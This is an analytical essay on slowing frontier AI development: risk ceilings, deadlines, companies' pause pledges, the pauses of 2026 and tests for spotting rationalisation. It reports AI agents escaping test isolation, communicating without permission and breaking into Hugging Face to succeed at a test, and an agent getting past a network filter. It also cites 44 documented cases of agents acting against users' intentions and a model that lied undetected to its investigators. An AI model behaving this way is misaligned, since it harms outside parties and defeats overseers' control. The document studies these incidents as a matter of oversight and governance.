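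Proposals for slowing AI usually include a risk ceiling, a development deadline, or both. A risk ceiling is a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe that a developer may impose in a given period, such as 1 per cent a month. A development deadline limits how late each new level of capability may arrive, usually because a rival would otherwise catch up. A company that stops to stay under a ceiling may have to start again before it is ready in order to meet a deadline.

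### Four ways to slow a developer

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies.

| Option | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers | They could store up training data for later, and safety research would get no computing power |
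| Computing floors | At least 70 per cent goes to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while systems are still fairly weak |
| Older research models | Companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company stays below, for example, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month | Everything depends on outside assessors, whom companies would press for lower estimates |

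The group would start with the pause, which needs almost no preparation, then move to one of the two middle options and eventually to the ceiling. Its members are confident that the government should slow companies sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether it should do so now.

Under the second option, a company would have to publish everything it does with its safety allowance. Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, so a company could label capability research as safety research, but it would gain little because its competitors would get the results too.

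The risk ceiling comes closest to limiting what people fear. It also lets a company move faster when it has good evidence of safety, and rewards it for choosing a safer design even if it is less efficient. But the AI Futures Project concedes that a ceiling of 1 per cent a month is "enormously high". The US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One per cent a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash. Three companies that each stayed at the limit would together create a risk of about 30 per cent in a year (1 − 0.99³⁶).

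### Can a company keep both promises?

The economist Li Gan uses the group's figures to work out whether a ceiling and a deadline are compatible. In his model, a developer divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed they get 45, 50 and 5 per cent. The danger at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard here is the danger from running the current model, and step hazard is the danger from building a more capable one. Whatever researchers learn about safety from an early model also protects people from later ones. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger.

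Gan measures hazards as monthly rates, which can be larger than 1. A steady rate of 2 a month, for example, means an 86 per cent chance of catastrophe within the month (1 − e^(−2)). His central calculation has five steps:

1. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
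3. To bring it down that far, researchers must halve it about 5.8 times.
4. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.
5. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months in all.

So the two promises might be compatible. But the 17.2 months include no time for making AI more capable and don't account for step hazard. They also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take more than 30 months, and nobody could keep both promises.

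In Gan's own plan, the company stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original schedule a year late, giving an eighth of its enlarged supply of computing power to capability research and the rest to safety. This plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in his full-speed scenario. If his assumption about productivity is right, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that there is none.

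Under the plan, customers would receive no AI services for the first 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The five-year loss is that small because computing power and the quality of AI grow so quickly that the later years account for most of the value. A company would still have to survive the first 30 months without selling anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, so investors would presumably object.

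A regulator who is sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes can use a version that loses less value. The company learns for seven and a half months, then gives 21 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. The five-year loss drops to 4.1 per cent and the remaining risk is 8 per cent, though customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

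### Judgements in the model

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of permitted delay are the AI Futures Project's judgements, as is its estimate that a risk ceiling could cut the danger to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan uses that 40 per cent to estimate how productive safety research is. He assumes that the figure reflects a 12-month pause, and concludes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. The even split between state and step hazard and the rate at which extra computing power speeds up safety research are also assumptions.

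Some of these numbers strongly affect the results. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of the danger of 5 to 10 per cent, far below 75. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, and the ceiling and the productivity of safety research stayed the same, the period of full safety effort required under his formulas would fall from 17 months to about six. The 8 and 13 per cent figures are therefore best read as consequences of one group's opinions.

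The level of the ceiling is also chosen in an odd way, based on what a country might manage without losing its lead. Gan sets it so that a company slowing down just enough to obey it uses up exactly the year the deadline allows. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests setting it at whatever the United States could achieve alone. A ceiling chosen this way may allow much more danger than the benefits could justify.

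A monthly ceiling also does little to limit the total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. His plan carries much less risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator could avoid relying on this by also setting a limit for the whole period.

Learning first works well only if knowledge gained on early models still applies to later ones. Suppose half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end of the period, and the productivity of safety research triples as models improve. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to about month nine. Pausing at that point cuts the risk from 75 to 27 per cent, while pausing at the start cuts it to 30 per cent. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for pausing late. But a late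 pause cannot undo earlier breaches of Gan's ceiling, and in this case no 12-month pause of this kind would keep the danger below it, whenever the pause began.

The transition argument depends most on the assumption that the danger ends after the 18 or 30 months. Gan suggests that an AI that outperforms top experts might help align its successors if people still control it. That is possible, but it repeats the assumption that the danger is temporary, and the model gives people who doubt that assumption no reason to accept it.

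If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a company that slows down to obey the ceiling falls 25 months behind schedule. If it is a quarter as productive, the company falls 52 months behind. The deadline allows a delay of only 12 months, so the company would have to break either the ceiling or the deadline, and a company or a government should say in advance which. If the deadline always takes priority, the ceiling limits the danger only when safety turns out to be easy.

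### Letting tests decide

In the version of Bostrom's timing model that includes safety tests, the developer chooses a rule in advance for responding to the test results instead of setting a launch date. It runs a new test each time safety work has cut the system's risk by another fifth, then either launches or keeps working. The average delay is short in most of his scenarios, with systems launching early if they keep passing and waiting if they keep failing.

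This kind of rule has an advantage over any fixed pause, which delays a safe system for as long as a dangerous one. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to base their decisions on the results.

Under his starting assumptions, one failed test raises the expected risk from 50 to about 80 per cent. If the same system then passes, the two results cancel out and the expected risk returns to 50 per cent. But if the developer published only the pass, everyone else would put the risk at about 20 per cent. An exit condition based on tests should therefore require the developer to publish every result, and to state before testing how many failures would stop the launch.

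### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment.

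This was a real exit condition, but a loose one, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined. It also led Anthropic to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, to meet its own standard for the third level. Anthropic put that standard into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

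Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
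- The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.
- A company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The company cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that the world might become less safe if one company paused alone. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a statement to Business Insider also mentioned "heightened competition".

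Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside reviewers examine in some circumstances. It separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July 2026.

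Any exit condition could run into the problem of unclear tests. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends.

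When the evidence is unclear, a rule to stop if the model is shown to be dangerous has no effect, but a rule to stop unless the model is shown to be safe would halt development. Anthropic was somewhat cautious in this way, since it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The company could also have promised not to train a more capable model until the trial of the last one had finished. That would have delayed it by months, and it might have lost its place at the frontier.

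In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, with an explanation, before reaching the levels at which it thought compliance might be impossible. Its original plan had also assumed that governments would help by then. But people make binding promises largely for times when keeping them is hard. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

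### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had already made its own limits depend on its competitors. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger.

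OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to follow the least careful company, though OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

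The clause makes some sense when the danger is misuse, because blocking instructions for a weapon in one chatbot achieves less if anyone can already get them from another. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's dangerous system doesn't make a company's own system any less likely to escape.

Both companies now have rules that loosen when a competitor is careless or close behind. A company could also promise to stop when its competitors stop. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such promises could hold if companies could see one another's behaviour quickly enough.

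### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

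Four days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest danger level, for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The pause had probably made OpenAI's training safer, but it had not led the company to conclude that a model at that level should stay unreleased.

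A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent in training got past a network filter. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This gives the pause an exit condition, but outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI is confident or whether its confidence is justified.

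On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Bostrom's rule, because a test result appears to have stopped the launch even though the company had strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

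These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because two leading companies stopped work that mattered to them without a treaty or law requiring it. But the known pauses in August lasted only weeks, and the companies chose when to begin and end them. Shelving a release also removes only some of the danger, because the developer can still use the model internally.

### What Amodei proposed

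In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
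2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how companies train their models, and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Earlier promises had no outside observer who could tell whether a company had met a condition, and the evaluators could fill that role. But the plan, as The Indian Express describes it, does not give them the power to stop a training run.

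The plan in effect limits how long a slowdown can last, since Amodei insists that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. But the plan doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so if a year of safety work went badly, a company couldn't use it to decide whether to keep waiting or accept the danger.

The response also showed that people understand slowing down differently. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but the companies would still build more capable systems and run them internally. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's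 Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Limits from outside the company

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the employees who signed July's open letter asking for government help with a slowdown. A law could bind every American company at once, and no company could repeal it when it became inconvenient.

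The existing laws do much less than that. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. GovAI says these rules built on voluntary policies like Anthropic's.

California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but only while it remains in the framework. The developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a pledge to pause if it explained why.

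The EU's AI Act contains a stronger power, because it lets somebody outside the company impose a halt. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. But the power covers only the European market, so a developer could still train the model in the United States and use it there.

Amodei proposed principles for further legislation in his November essay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states. Mowshowitz doubts that the standards Anthropic hopes other companies will copy are anywhere near good enough. He also objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to set them.

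Gan's analysis suggests that a fixed speed limit would let everyone know roughly when each level of capability will arrive, but the danger at that point would depend on how well safety research has gone. A risk ceiling fixes the danger instead and leaves the date uncertain. Companies and generals will tend to prefer the speed limit because they can plan around it. People who would accept the dangerous phase only if the risk stays low have more reason to want the ceiling, if independent assessors can measure the danger and the law lets the date slip.

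## How to tell a justification from an excuse

A company that finds a speed limit easier to plan around than a risk ceiling may come to believe, perhaps correctly, that the speed limit is also safer. But it is rationalising if it would have chosen the speed limit whatever the evidence on safety.

A rationalisation is a reason that a person may believe, and that may even be true, but that their decision does not depend on. It differs from a lie and from an honest mistake. Suppose a man wants a new car and tells his wife that the old one is unsafe. If he knows it is safe, he is lying. If he has misread the garage's report, he has made a mistake, and a mechanic can talk him out of buying. If he is rationalising, he may believe what he says, but once the mechanic reassures him, he will find another reason to buy, such as how much petrol the old car uses.

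In a company, different people may give the reasons and make the decision. Investors may want the next model for the money, while the researchers who build it sincerely expect it to cure diseases. Companies also tend to attract people who accept the case for building advanced AI, and some of those who stop accepting it leave, as Coxon did. Everyone who remains may be honest, even if nothing they could learn would change the company's plans.

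### How people come to believe convenient things

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position, and they talked about the quality of the stockings instead.

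Motivated reasoning is the habit of finding and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people do this only as far as they can build a case that seems reasonable to them. Intelligent people may be better at building such a case. Häggström, for example, considers Amodei clever enough to see the faults in Bostrom's argument for speed but highly motivated to miss them.

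One of the best demonstrations is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues. Pairs of students read the same evidence about a road accident, guessed what a judge would award and then tried to settle. When they learned which side they were on before reading, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. The students could earn money for accurate guesses, so they had good reason to be fair, but knowing their side first still changed how they read the evidence.

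People also check bad news more thoroughly than good news. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave students a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme problem. The strip never changed colour. Students who took this as a sign of ill health waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. A developer could make the same mistake with safety tests. If a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each time, and the developer repeats a failed test up to twice, the model has an 87.5 per cent chance of eventually passing (1 − 0.5³).

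The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who think of themselves as decent manage to do harm. His answer was moral disengagement, a set of habits of thought that stop people from feeling guilty. Four of these habits are particularly relevant here.

| Habit | What people do | How it might sound from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Present the harm as serving a worthy cause | "This model will cure cancer" |
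| Mild labels | Give the harm a harmless name | "The agent showed unexpected behaviour" |
| Flattering comparison | Set their conduct beside something worse | "Our rivals take far less care" |
| Shifted responsibility | Treat someone else as the real cause | "The race leaves us no choice" |

In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, students believed they were giving people electric shocks for making poor decisions. They chose stronger shocks when a team shared responsibility for the level, and when they had overheard someone describe the victims as little better than animals. Thirty years later, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that American prison staff who carried out executions scored higher on moral disengagement than guards who took no part. The prison study cannot show whether moral disengagement helped staff do the work or resulted from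 it. The experiment is better evidence of cause, though giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from deciding to train a model.

Any of the four statements in the table might still be true. A model might cure cancer, and a rival might be more careless. Recognising one of Bandura's habits in a claim is therefore a reason to check the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

### Why AI companies press on

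Häggström considers why the heads of AI companies continue despite a risk he considers unacceptable. He rules out ignorance, since they have publicly discussed the possibility of extinction for years. He suggests four explanations: they think someone else would build the technology anyway, each company believes it should get there first, their staff are confident they can handle alignment, and the market rewards speed.

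He supports the second explanation with the companies' own history. The founders of DeepMind wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped inspire Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been right to distrust the one before, but the result was four competitors instead of one.

Häggström admits that guessing at other people's psychology can be uncharitable and stresses that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. In a later essay, he suspects that Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Outsiders have no good way to check this, but they can more easily examine what a company did, when, and what it would have taken to stop it.

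### Seven tests

1. Did the decision-makers examine the alternatives before they decided? Once people have chosen, they tend to read the evidence as Babcock's students did. A developer passes if a document dated before the decision compares the plan with the best safer option, as the American rule for enhanced pathogens once required. It fails if the comparison first appears in a reply to critics.
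2. Did they state the risk beforehand? After the event, almost anyone can describe the outcome as the kind of thing they were prepared to accept. A developer passes by publishing an estimate, with its reasons, before it begins. Saying only that the risk is "acceptable" is a failure.
3. Did the harm itself produce the benefit, or merely accompany it? A surgeon has to cut the skin to remove a tumour but does not have to infect the wound, so the patient's recovery justifies the cut and not the infection. A developer fails if it uses the value of an experiment to defend an accident that the experiment did not need.
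4. Is there an exit condition? Without one, the promise of later benefits never runs out. A developer passes if outsiders can tell when it must stop, and fails if only the developer can.
5. Would the argument permit almost any level of risk? If it would, the facts about the danger are doing no work. A developer can pass by naming a risk at which it would stop, provided the figure is low enough to matter.
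6. Does someone without a stake judge it? Good intentions did not protect Babcock's students from bias. A developer passes if the reviewers can see the evidence, publish without permission and refuse approval. It fails if it chooses them, limits what they see and decides what to do with their answer.
7. Does the conclusion change when its stated reason lapses? This comes closest to the definition of rationalisation. Rotblat passed when he left the bomb project after learning that Germany had given up. A company fails if it immediately finds another reason to do exactly what it was doing.

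Häggström complains that in some of Bostrom's cases an immediate launch is the best choice even at a 95 per cent risk, which looks like a failure of the fifth test. Bostrom can partly answer this, because waiting is sometimes better in his timing model. But someone who took only the 97 per cent limit from his paper could use it to argue for launching nearly anything.

Failing a single test does not prove that someone is rationalising. A new reason for an old plan may be a good one, and people sometimes have to act before they can estimate a risk. Several failures are stronger evidence, especially if they all favour the person making the decision.

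### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel ignites unevenly in the cylinder, and it prevented carmakers from building more powerful and efficient engines. The fuel went on sale in 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that omitted the word "lead".

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. According to *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, General Motors then paid for a study by the Bureau of Mines, a government agency, and the terms eventually gave the company approval over what the bureau published. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey plant that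 made the additive. A company official suggested that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard.

At a government conference in May 1925, an executive of the company that sold the fuel called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and described better motor fuel as essential to civilisation. The month before, Midgley had called it "the only material available" for the purpose. William Kovarik's *Ethyl-Leaded Gasoline* (2005) showed that Midgley knew otherwise. He had applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and petrol in 1920 and praised alcohol to other engineers the following year. In 1925, while lead's future was in doubt, General Motors was also preparing a substitute fuel that contained alcohol.

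Lead had advantages over alcohol. A few grams could treat a gallon, whereas alcohol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel. General Motors could also patent the use of lead in petrol and earn money on every gallon, which it could not do with ordinary alcohol. The company could have argued that lead was cheaper and that the saving was worth the danger. That argument would have required an estimate of the danger, and it would have been much less impressive than a claim that lead was necessary.

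Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical adviser, offered something like an exit condition. He promised that the companies would stop selling the fuel if someone showed that it was actually endangering the public. But for decades the companies paid for most of the research that might have shown this, much of it in Kehoe's own laboratory. His rule also let sales continue until someone proved the danger, however large it might be.

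An outside committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use might produce dangers it had not been able to observe, and it asked for further government studies, which did not follow. The companies could truthfully say that independent experts had cleared the fuel if they left out the warning.

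Supporters of lead had also argued that efficient engines would save scarce oil. Large discoveries ended the fear of a shortage by about 1930, but leaded petrol kept spreading. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. In a 2022 study, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

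Leaded petrol therefore does badly on nearly every test. Midgley's claim about alternatives looks more like a lie than a rationalisation, given what he had written a few years earlier. But whatever he believed, his patent application was enough to show that the argument from necessity was false.

### The tests that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Some of them escaped the environment meant to isolate them, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find ways to succeed at the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

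OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to estimate the most the models could do, and its usual filters would have stopped them from trying. This is a good reason, because a developer needs to know how well a model could attack before deciding how to protect the public, and it can learn little about that from a model that refuses to attack anything.

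But the reason covers only part of what happened.

| Feature of the tests | Did the measurement need it? | A safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Models willing to attempt an attack | Yes | Keep it, with stronger containment |
| Filters that block attacks turned off | Mostly | Let attacks on the practice target continue, but raise an alarm if an agent goes anywhere else |
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | Partly, to find the limit of the models' ability | Cap the effort and give agents a way to stop |
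| A possible route to outside systems | No | Put everything the agents need inside the test |
| Carrying on after warning signs | No | Stop until someone has explained them |

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. The test would have been at least as good a measurement if they had never reached Hugging Face.

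OpenAI could reply that the break-in showed that abilities measured in a laboratory also work against real systems. That is useful to know, but the agents' victim had not agreed to be a target. Companies regularly pay security testers to attack them, and OpenAI could have looked for a company that was willing.

OpenAI had warnings early enough to act on them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen related behaviour a month before. After a separate security problem in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. The company says the leaders who handled that problem did not know the significance of what colleagues had already seen, which suggests poor communication more than a decision to take the risk. But the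 test's safety depended on the agents being isolated, and people at OpenAI had evidence by late May that they were not.

The industry had also received a general warning. In May METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published a study of agents at the major developers that documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

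According to a heading in the contents of OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails used on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. So the company already had tools that could have raised the alarm. It also promised stricter controls in July "at the cost of research velocity", and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how it temporarily slowed its work to meet higher standards. Better containment had therefore been possible, and would mostly have required more time. OpenAI deserves credit for accepting that delay afterwards, since a company that was only making excuses would have changed less.

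The argument for turning off a model's safeguards to test it still needs a limit. The more dangerous the model might be, the more useful it is to know what it can do, so the argument gets stronger as the test becomes more dangerous. One possible limit would be to forbid the test until outside experts have tried and failed to break out of the test environment. This would be weaker protection against a model that was better at breaking out than the experts were.

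Anthropic's case is simpler. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. There were three victims, and the company had misconfigured the tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that the models ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions. Nobody learns anything about a model's ability by setting up its test wrongly, so the need for the tests does not justify the mistake.

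Both incidents look more like carelessness than rationalisation. If either company answered questions about the victims by explaining how important the tests were, that answer would be an excuse.

### Who investigated

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one working for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their 91-page account was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own and included details that embarrassed the company, so the investigation was more than a formality.

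The investigation was also less than a full independent review. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth, with access to the models and their training data.

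### What the staff say

Employees know more than outside reviewers, but many hold shares that would lose value if their company stopped training models. A warning from one of them carries some extra weight because it goes against the speaker's financial interest, while reassurance carries less.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared their leaders would put profit first.

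The companies disagreed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again "even when it costs us". It also said, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This counts against one proposed solution, to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only limited access. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised that the company would not speed up until it had enough confidence in the safety of its models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

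Anonymous sources cannot show how many of their colleagues agree with them, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist than people who are not worried. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several of Coxon's colleagues openly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it. OpenAI replied that its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. If the researchers are right, OpenAI may have given a good reason for a change it made partly under pressure, so rationalisation can favour caution too.

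On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. The three denied leaking to the press and warned that the dismissals would make others afraid to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the company's defence against that charge.

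Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. A company that builds dangerous systems has secrets to protect. But if employees come to believe they could lose their jobs for helping outside investigators, even an honest company will receive fewer warnings.

### Objections to the tests

A self-interested argument can still be sound. A drug company profits from a medicine that works, and its motive has no effect on the patients' recovery. The motive matters when people have to take the company's word for something. Suppose that half of all projects are safe, and that an impartial reviewer approves 90 per cent of the safe ones and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. Her approval raises the chance that a project is safe from 50 to 82 per cent. Another reviewer, who wants the projects to go ahead, approves 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. His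 approval raises the chance only to 54 per cent. A project he approves might still be safe, but other people need evidence that does not depend on his judgement.

Strict tests could also block risks worth taking. The first surgeons to transplant hearts could not have reliably estimated the danger, and most of their early patients soon died. By the early 1970s most hospitals had given up the operation. A few teams continued, better drugs against rejection arrived, and heart transplants now save thousands of people a year. A rule that demanded a precise estimate of the danger might have stopped the surgeons from starting. However, their patients were already dying and could refuse, and each failure killed only one person. It makes sense to apply the tests more strictly when a mistake would kill people who never agreed to the risk, or when nobody could correct it afterwards.

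The most serious objection is that companies can meet the tests on paper. Managers can list alternatives only to dismiss them, choose a risk estimate that falls just below the limit and hire reviewers who want to be hired again. Experts reviewed leaded petrol and its makers promised to stop, but neither the review nor the promise did much good.

Some evidence is harder to fake. A company can publish its failed tests along with its successes, and let someone else choose and pay the reviewers. The share of projects that reviewers have rejected is also useful evidence. If impartial reviewers would reject one project in ten, the chance that they would approve 50 in a row is about half of one per cent (0.9⁵⁰). A company with such a record may have had 50 excellent projects, but more likely its reviewers are reluctant to reject any.
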